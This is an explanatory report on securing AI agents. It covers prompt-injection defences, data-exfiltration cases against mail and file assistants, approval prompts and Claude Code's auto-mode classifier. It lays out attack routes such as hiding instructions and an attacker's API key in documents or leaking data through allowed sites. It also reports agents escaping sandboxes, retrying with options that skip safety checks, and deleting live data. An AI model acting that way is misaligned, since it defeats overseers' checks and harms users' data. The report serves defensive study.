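Wang and colleagues' defence, AuthorityFlow, is meant to recover the lost tasks by making trust depend on the request. Before the agent fills in the details of an action, a model works out which sources may determine each detail. For the plumbing invoice, it might let the email set the amount but not the account number. The system then traces each value to its source and blocks the action if that source was not allowed to set it. When the researchers removed this dependence on the request, AuthorityFlow completed only 59.72% of harmless tasks, which suggests that fixed rules about trust cause much of the loss.

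But AuthorityFlow relies on the judgement of the model that does the checking. Attacks succeeded 9.03% of the time with Qwen3.6-27B as the checker and 24.31% with Llama-3.3-70B. A vendor who adopts it partly returns to the kind of defence CaMeL was meant to replace.

SPILLWAY, a system by Lim and colleagues, avoids most of this dependence by checking only an action's destination. Many tools return structured data, in which an email's sender or a payment's recipient has its own field, separate from the message text. SPILLWAY allows an action if the user named the destination or it appeared in such a field. It normally refuses an address or account number that appears only in free text, where attackers usually have to put theirs. A local model can reverse some refusals, for example when the user asks the agent to write to an address in the meeting notes.

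The researchers tested SPILLWAY with three models in all four AgentDojo settings. The average attack success rate fell from 30.5% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%. SPILLWAY added less than half a second and less than one model call per task, while three rival defences, including DRIFT, added 2.2 to 13.6 calls.

These results probably overstate SPILLWAY's security against a determined attacker. One of its rules removes text that matches the benchmark's standard attack template. That rule can't explain the whole result, because on one model the destination check blocked every attack even without the rule. Stronger attacks, written by a model trained to write them, succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but nobody had adapted them to SPILLWAY. The three models tested were also small or old.

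The invoice remains the difficult case because the local model, used alone, approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user asked the agent to "pay the bill". SPILLWAY prevents this by removing suspicious passages before the agent reads them, and by never using the local model to check a destination that appears in the removed text. The destination check also can't help when false information goes to the right person, as when Copilot for Word put wrong figures into a report.

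### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a simpler form of containment in ChatGPT, an optional setting that blocks outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Sending the data out is the last step in most thefts by prompt injection. The setting does not try to recognise attacks. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on June 4.

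Users give up many features for this protection. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages when the setting is on, so its information may be out of date. It can't download files or fetch images from the web. Agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from online sources, are unavailable. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services and any changes to connected apps that conflict with its protections. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people and recommends it for those who handle sensitive data.

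Several risks remain with the setting on. A planted instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Business accounts can keep connected apps, and their administrators have to decide which actions are safe. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything an attacker might see. The setting does not affect network access in Codex. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat, and they are most likely to do so when they need the live web, which is when they most need protection.

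Willison likes the design because its limits don't depend on an AI's judgement, and because the ability to send data out is the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making the tool much less useful. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop someone determined to steal data.

### Leaks through permitted routes

Most products can't block all outgoing traffic, so they allow it only to approved destinations. In several recent cases, researchers found a way to send private data through one of those destinations.

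*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, describes such a leak in a mail assistant. Superhuman's product could load images only from approved sites, including Google Docs, but that site also hosts Google Forms, which can accept answers through a web address. A planted email made the assistant put private messages into such an address and present it as an image, so the user's browser sent the messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report and released a patch a day later. PromptArmor also found related leaks in Superhuman's other products and in the mail assistant's web search, and Superhuman released the last patches on January 11.

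Claude Cowork had a similar weakness. Its sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers because the product couldn't work without them, but those servers also store customers' files. An attacker could hide instructions in a document, along with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Cowork would upload the user's files to that account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* disclosed the problem two days after the product's release. Anthropic then added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it carries that session's own credential.

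Anthropic now thinks of each entry on its list of approved sites as permission to use every function at that site. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but approving Anthropic's own address had let Cowork upload files to anyone's account there.

The third leak was in the tool that Claude's chat product uses to fetch web pages. To prevent an attacker from putting private data into a web address, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had entered or that its search tool had returned. But as Willison (2026) explains, the fetch tool could also follow links on a page it had fetched. In July, the researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose links stood for letters of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to open, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from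 following links on fetched pages.

### Whether the fixes add up

An attacker who finds one route closed will try another. Suppose stolen data can leave a product by three routes, and an attacker's chance of success is 60% by the first, 50% by the second and 2% by the third. If the attacker always uses the easiest open route, closing the first lowers the chance of success only from 60% to 50%. Closing the second as well lowers it to 2%, but only because the first is already closed.

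The second route was already open and the fix didn't make it any easier, so this isn't strictly a risk shift. In an accident, usually no one is looking for another route, so a limit that blocks one route can remove most of the risk. But agents sometimes look for other routes themselves. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and warns that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions.

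Some of the fixes block more than others. Removing a single site from an approved list leaves every other site's functions available. Cowork's checkpoint blocks uploads to all other Anthropic accounts, whatever the attacker writes. The change to the page-fetching tool also blocks a whole class of addresses, but the tool can still open search results, so its safety now depends on attackers being unable to fill those results with their own addresses.

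A thorough fix in one product can leave the same route open in another. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described uploads to an attacker's Anthropic account in October 2025, three months before Cowork existed. Anthropic first closed the report, then said it should not have. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that Oasis Security found a leak through the same file service in Claude's chat product. Anthropic was still addressing that leak at the time.

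Microsoft also repeated an earlier weakness. A year after it fixed EchoLeak, Willison reported that another of its products, Copilot Cowork, could email its own user without approval, and that images in those emails could again leak data when the user opened them. The fixes described here reduced the routes available in each product, and none seems to have opened a new one. But vendors keep releasing products with new connections, so the total number of routes may still be growing.

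## Does asking a person to approve each action make tools safer?

CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two can both leave the decision to a person when fixed rules don't settle a case. Many tools do this much more often. Before running a tool call, the harness shows the user an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse that one action.

Approval prompts seemed like the natural safeguard because they restore a step that chatbots had, when a person read every answer before anything happened. The user also knows things that the model doesn't, such as which suppliers they have already paid, so they might catch a mistake that a second model would also make. But the prompts help only if the user reads them and understands what the action will do.

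### Watching a reliable machine

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

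Bainbridge argues that the human monitor of an automatic system "has been given an impossible task." Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check it. If the computer considers more factors and decides faster than the operator can, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

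A programmer can click "approve" as thoughtlessly as a plant operator can copy a number into a log. The programmer is busier than the operator because they must answer every prompt, but dangerous requests are rare among the harmless ones.

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3%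 to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so the drop could be larger or smaller in practice.

Security warnings have a similar record. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. The design of a warning strongly affects how well it works.

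Agents' approval prompts are often badly designed. Zhong and colleagues point out that they show a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains. An uninformative prompt contributed to the failure in 31 of their 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

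### What users do with prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts in Claude Code with an automatic check, called *auto mode*, as the default on several plans. Anthropic justified the change with data showing that users approved 97% of the prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. But when the agent presents a plan before starting, users reject it 39% of the time. They may do so because they dislike the approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement, but people evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

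Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules that were equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode adds a check on actions that previously ran without one.

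### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of permission:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers can review and undo them with version control.
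3. A classifier judges everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly.

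The classifier checks each action for more than 20 kinds of danger, such as destroying data or disabling logs, and checks whether the user authorised it. A vague request isn't enough to authorise an action. If the user says "clean up old branches", the agent shouldn't delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

When the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. The agent may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts. If nobody is there to answer them, it ends the run. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

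In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

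By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs and a configuration for US health data still start with manual approval.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The study recorded the tester's answer but never ran the command.

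Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full set of results:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, so human review was less effective where it was most needed.

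Human review also got worse as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. Bainbridge's account would predict this decline, although here it came from repeated requests rather than from watching a display on which little happens.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. A deleted database wouldn't have hurt them, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer with access to a company's live systems might well refuse more often. The study therefore shows that people who click through prompts by habit are a poor safeguard, but it doesn't measure how well careful review works. Low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions as easily, since the testers had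 equally little at stake at the start.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. The study also didn't test disguised attacks like Rehberger's. Willison (2026) relays in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger's attacks got past auto mode in most trials.

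### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, where people had something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that reached the level of damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, and auto mode did better at every level of severity tested.

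This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so a lower rate of serious harm in one mode doesn't necessarily mean that mode is safer. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.0% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

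Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those who follow that advice will use manual approval for the work that can do the most damage, so more serious harm in manual sessions could partly reflect riskier work. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes, but these would favour auto mode only if it graded the two groups differently.

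The tester study compared both kinds of review on identical commands, but it gave people artificial work. The flagged sessions were real but may not have been comparable. Despite these different weaknesses, both sets of data point the same way, so auto mode probably stops more of the obviously dangerous actions than the typical user does. However, all the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and wants users to leave its agents running for longer.

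### Limits that nobody wrote down

Auto mode does much worse when an action is dangerous only because of something the user left unsaid. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs in a range that included other people's jobs. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

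One cause was the rule that lets agents edit project files without a check. When the usual command for deleting stored items wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that listed them instead, and the classifier never checked that edit. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Later versions still performed poorly on the same tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checks in three products in November. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Each check was tested on its own agent's actions, so the rates aren't a strict ranking. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reduce the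 misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

Most of these misses happened because the rules had not been stated. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted. When the researchers added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

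The researchers took those rules from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often won't be. The result still shows that users can contribute information an automatic check would have to infer, such as whose files they meant. Neither study tested whether users would have refused the same actions, and a prompt that showed only a job number would have given them little chance to notice the problem.

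### When people do refuse

People refuse much more often if the prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. By comparison, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

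The studies differed in ways that should have made Yan's participants more careful. They answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the requests. After a few bad requests, a person has a reason to keep reading. An agent in real use makes far fewer bad requests, so a participant who stayed alert for 11 minutes might not stay alert for a working day.

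Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows a planted instruction to copy the raw invoice data into a file, then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so an ordinary approval prompt would not reveal the problem.

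They gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
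| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Going from a log to a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" may also have helped, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, which few users would tolerate.

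### Fewer, larger decisions

If careful decisions take time and attention, a tool should ask people to make them only for the actions that matter most. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system, uses a model to decide which actions need a person's approval. It asks about actions that are irreversible or could do harm, but not about an ordinary web search.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could remove nearly all prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined close to a million tool calls by its customers' software and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about twice in 250 tool calls. The estimate relies on a model to classify each call, though, and an irreversible action that the model misclassified as reversible would run without a prompt.

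A filter also makes each remaining prompt more likely to involve a dangerous action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who reviews every action has to find it among 999 harmless ones. If a check missed 11% of dangerous actions, wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones, and sent the user only what it flagged, the user would see about five requests, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. Those rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a filter could bring the user's task closer to the one in Yan's study.

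Filtering alone isn't enough, because the person can still approve an action they should reject. For one group in Yan's study, an automatic check sent participants ten of the 18 actions to review, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. If a filter is this accurate, it may be safer to block what it flags and require a deliberate step to override the block, as auto mode does for its most serious category.

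People can also decide in advance by setting general rules. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about, and blocked about 40% of all excessive actions. People who would have refused an action may have been more likely to choose "never", which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. But that can't explain why the group blocked fewer excessive actions overall than the people who had set no rules. Yan recruited some participants only for this group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a safeguard works.

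Specific limits may work better than general rules. "Delete only my own files from the test system" specifies what the agent may delete, which "ask before deleting" doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that both agents and automatic checks followed such limits much more reliably than unstated ones. A good time to set limits is when approving a plan, because the user is already thinking about the whole task. But approving a plan doesn't cover what the agent does when something unexpected happens. PocketOS's founder would presumably have approved a plan to fix a problem in the practice area, and that plan wouldn't have mentioned deleting the live database. The harness has to enforce the limits, or at least ask the user before the agent exceeds them.

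Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

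The data fit that interpretation but don't show that monitoring prevents harm. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. They also interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Software is also unusually easy to monitor, since a programmer can test the result before releasing it, but someone supervising a payment assistant may not notice a mistake until the supplier complains.

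Monitoring works best when mistakes develop slowly and the user can undo them. A programmer who sees an agent redesigning the wrong page can stop it and restore the old version. Nobody could have stopped the deletion of PocketOS's database in time. Someone has to decide whether to allow an action like that before it runs, and they are more likely to decide well if they haven't already answered 50 prompts about harmless commands.

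## What new weaknesses do safeguards bring with them?

An agent that stops to ask a question can avoid a wrong guess. But the answer enters the context window when the agent is waiting for instructions. If an attacker can insert text into that answer, the agent may be more likely to follow it than the same text on a web page. Training, filters and security software can also create new vulnerabilities.

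### Answers that carry instructions

In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for clarification makes agents easier to hijack. They used 728 pairs from the AgentDojo benchmark, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. From each task they deleted one detail that only the user could supply. For example, "When is my next yoga class?" became "When is my next class?", so the agent had to ask which class the user meant. In the attack, the answer supplied the missing detail but also included the attacker's goal, such as emailing everyone the user was meeting that day.

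The researchers compared these answers with attacks planted in a tool's output, both when the request was complete and after the agent had asked its question. Attack success rates were:

| Model | Tool output, complete request | Tool output, after asking | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
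| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% |

The last two columns cover only the 54% to 81% of tasks in which the model asked a question. When the researchers compared identical tasks, nine of the ten models were clearly more vulnerable to a planted answer than to a planted tool output. The difference ranged from 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 46.3 for Kimi K2.5. Opus 4.7 showed no clear difference.

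Sehwag and colleagues separate two possible causes of the increase. An agent that has just asked a question may be more open to instructions from any source, or it may treat the answer as more authoritative than a tool's output. On identical tasks, asking first made the two Gemini models slightly more vulnerable to planted tool outputs but made DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 less vulnerable. Most of the increase therefore came from the greater authority given to answers. With o3, a planted answer succeeded about as often as an attack written into the user's own request (34.0% against 33.5%).

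The wording of the attacks probably also contributed. A language model wrote each planted answer to fit the agent's question and sound like casual chat, while the attacks in tool outputs followed the benchmark's standard method. Disguising an attack as part of the task can raise its success rate even when the channel stays the same.

An attacker also needs a way to tamper with the user's answer. The user might copy it from a document that the attacker has edited, or the agent might ask its question in a chat channel where other people can reply. If the user types the answer from memory into a private window, the attacker has neither route. If an attacker could tamper with one answer in 1,000, an agent running on o3 would carry out the attack about once in 3,000 questions.

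Filters helped only partly. Scanning messages for suspicious passages cut the attacks' success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the agent's tools after the answer cut it to 23.9%. A harness could do better by checking who replied and accepting only the kind of answer it needs. For example, if the mail assistant asks which supplier to pay and accepts only a choice from a list of saved suppliers, an attacker can't plant a sentence in the reply.

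With that restriction, asking is very likely a net gain. In the tests of overeager agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped far less often in the harness that tends to ask. The case for asking is weaker when an agent takes free-text answers from a channel that strangers can write to.

### Training that raises another risk

Training a model to avoid one failure changes parameters that also affect its other behaviour. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 models, each with a defence against harmful content, social bias or leaks of private information, and measured how each defence affected the two risks it didn't target.

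Of 166 comparisons with the undefended models, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change in the untargeted risk, which rose in 83 and fell in 45. These counts include some small changes, such as a relative rise of about 2%, so they don't measure how much total risk changed.

Training a small Llama model to erase private information raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 37% to 50%, one of the larger increases. A similar amount of training on school mathematics slightly lowered that share, so training alone doesn't explain the rise.

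Whether a defence raised or lowered other risks depended on the type of defence. Among the 18 models to which the researchers added defences themselves, defences against bias raised other risks in 22 comparisons and lowered them in 8. Defences against harmful content raised other risks in 9 and lowered them in 17. A vendor therefore can't assume either outcome.

A weak test can also miss the damage a safeguard does. After one Mistral model was trained to avoid harmful content, it refused direct requests for private information as often as before. But researchers' success rate at extracting email addresses it had memorised rose by 60%.

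Meng and colleagues traced part of the problem to neurons (small units inside the model) that raise one risk and lower another. When they kept the parameters attached to 83 such neurons fixed during the Llama model's privacy training, the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose only to 42%, and the training still met its privacy goal. Across five selected cases, this method removed 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in risk. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence.

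The study tested models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and no tools, and it left out filters and other software around the model. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how often training against prompt injection makes an agent worse at something else. That does happen. For example, StruQ training made a model refuse harmless exam questions. Sandboxes and permission rules can't cause side effects of this kind because they don't change the model's parameters.

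A vendor that trains a model against injection can detect side effects by measuring leaks, overstepping and ordinary task completion again after each round of training. Recent models resist injection so much better that only a severe side effect would cancel the gain, but a vendor that measures only injection wouldn't detect one.

### When nearly every block is a mistake

When dangerous actions are rare, even an accurate filter can be wrong almost every time it blocks something. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, then in every 10,000 actions auto mode would wrongly block about 40 and catch 0.83 dangerous ones on average, or about 48 wrongful blocks for each dangerous action caught.

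If $d$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $m$ the miss rate and $w$ the wrongful-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{d(1-m)}{d(1-m)+(1-d)w}$$

At the rates above, only 2% of blocks are correct, because dangerous actions are rare. For each one, the filter checks thousands of safe actions that it could block by mistake.

Auto mode's second stage exists largely to reduce these mistakes. The quick first stage, used alone, would miss only 6.6% of dangerous actions but wrongly block 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second look clears most of the wrongly flagged actions, but it also clears some of the dangerous ones. The number of wrongful blocks per catch depends heavily on how common danger is:

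| Dangerous actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 910 | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,100 | 482 |

Anthropic's August tests gave a lower miss rate, 11%, but no new figure for wrongful blocks. Lowering the miss rate to 11% in the calculation reduces the 48 only to 45. Fewer wrongful blocks would help much more. The 0.4% also comes from ordinary work by Anthropic's own staff, and harder tasks can produce a far higher rate. In the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues set, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

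These rates make it hard to judge a filter by how often it blocks something. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless actions has a 9.5% chance of including a block. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions are or whether the blocks were correct, we can't tell how many blocks prevented harm.

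Whether 48 wrongful blocks are too many depends on the consequences of each one. In Claude Code, a block usually leads to one retry. If a retry costs €0.10, the 48 blocks cost €4.80, which is worth paying if the dangerous action would have deleted a company's database. If each block interrupted a person, they would learn to ignore warnings that were wrong this often. A mail assistant that wrongly blocks a payment may also leave its user with a late fee.

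Blocking an agent's action can prompt it to try a more dangerous one. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Codex's automatic review, like auto mode, tells the agent not to work around a refusal. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a firmer limit, under which Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

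The most effective remedy is to give the filter fewer harmless actions to judge. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's internal agents. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, so the reviewing model had to judge only 720. It refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and reaches the reviewer, these figures imply that it wrongly blocks seven or eight actions for each dangerous one it catches.

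That comparison with auto mode is rough, because the companies tested different actions. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so the sandbox helps only if everything in it is safe to lose or leave unchecked. If the sandbox's limits are well chosen and retries are easy, the filter is worth having even though most of its blocks are mistakes. OpenAI advises customers who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's limits before making the reviewer more permissive.

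### When the check gives no answer

A filter can also fail to reach any decision, for example because its server is down, its reply is garbled or the conversation is too long for it to read. The harness must then either let the action run unchecked (*fail open*) or stop it (*fail closed*). Electronic locks involve the same trade-off in a power cut, since a door that unlocks lets people escape but also lets burglars in.

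An attacker may be able to make a filter fail by stalling the model that does the checking. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how hostile content can do this, leaving the agent unable to proceed until the check returns. The attacker then gets past a filter that fails open, but can only stop the work if the filter fails closed.

Suppose a filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If outages happen at random and one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a harness that fails open would let a dangerous action through because of an outage about once in 10 million actions. This low rate depends on outages and dangerous actions being unrelated, but an attacker would cause the outage just before the dangerous action. Failing closed would block ten actions in every 10,000, in addition to the 40 that the filter wrongly blocks anyway. These extra blocks would tend to come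 together and halt all work.

Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, though users can still approve actions themselves. In the first version of auto mode, repeated blocks ended the run when nobody was present. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues, so the user may have to rely on its final report to learn that a step is missing. Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately from refusals, with a note that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. This gives the agent less reason to abandon a harmless plan because of a slow server.

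Failing closed is the better default for payments, deletions and messages, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. But if an agent is halfway through moving a database, a blocked step could leave the data split between two places. The harness can reduce this danger by checking the whole operation before it starts, or by making sure it can reverse the steps already taken. With those precautions, a filter that fails closed is still a net gain, provided that users frustrated by outages don't switch it off.

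Some safeguards can fail without producing an error. Auto mode's classifier applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that contained the limit. The classifier would then approve actions that the user had forbidden, and neither kind of failure rule would apply because the classifier had returned a decision. Storing the limit as a fixed rule in the harness prevents this, because the rule blocks the action whatever remains in the conversation.

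### Security software as a way in

Security software often needs more access than the programs it protects. LiteLLM is an open-source *gateway*, a program that passes a company's requests to models from many vendors. A gateway gives the company one place to log requests, limit spending and run filters. To do this, it usually holds the access keys for all those vendors and can read everything that passes through it.

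A security tool can itself become a weakness if attackers compromise it. In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The added code searched the computers it ran on for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the break-in began with Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that they used when building their software.

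Prompt injection was not necessary, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would have made no difference. As at Cline, a seemingly harmless program could affect the release of widely trusted software.

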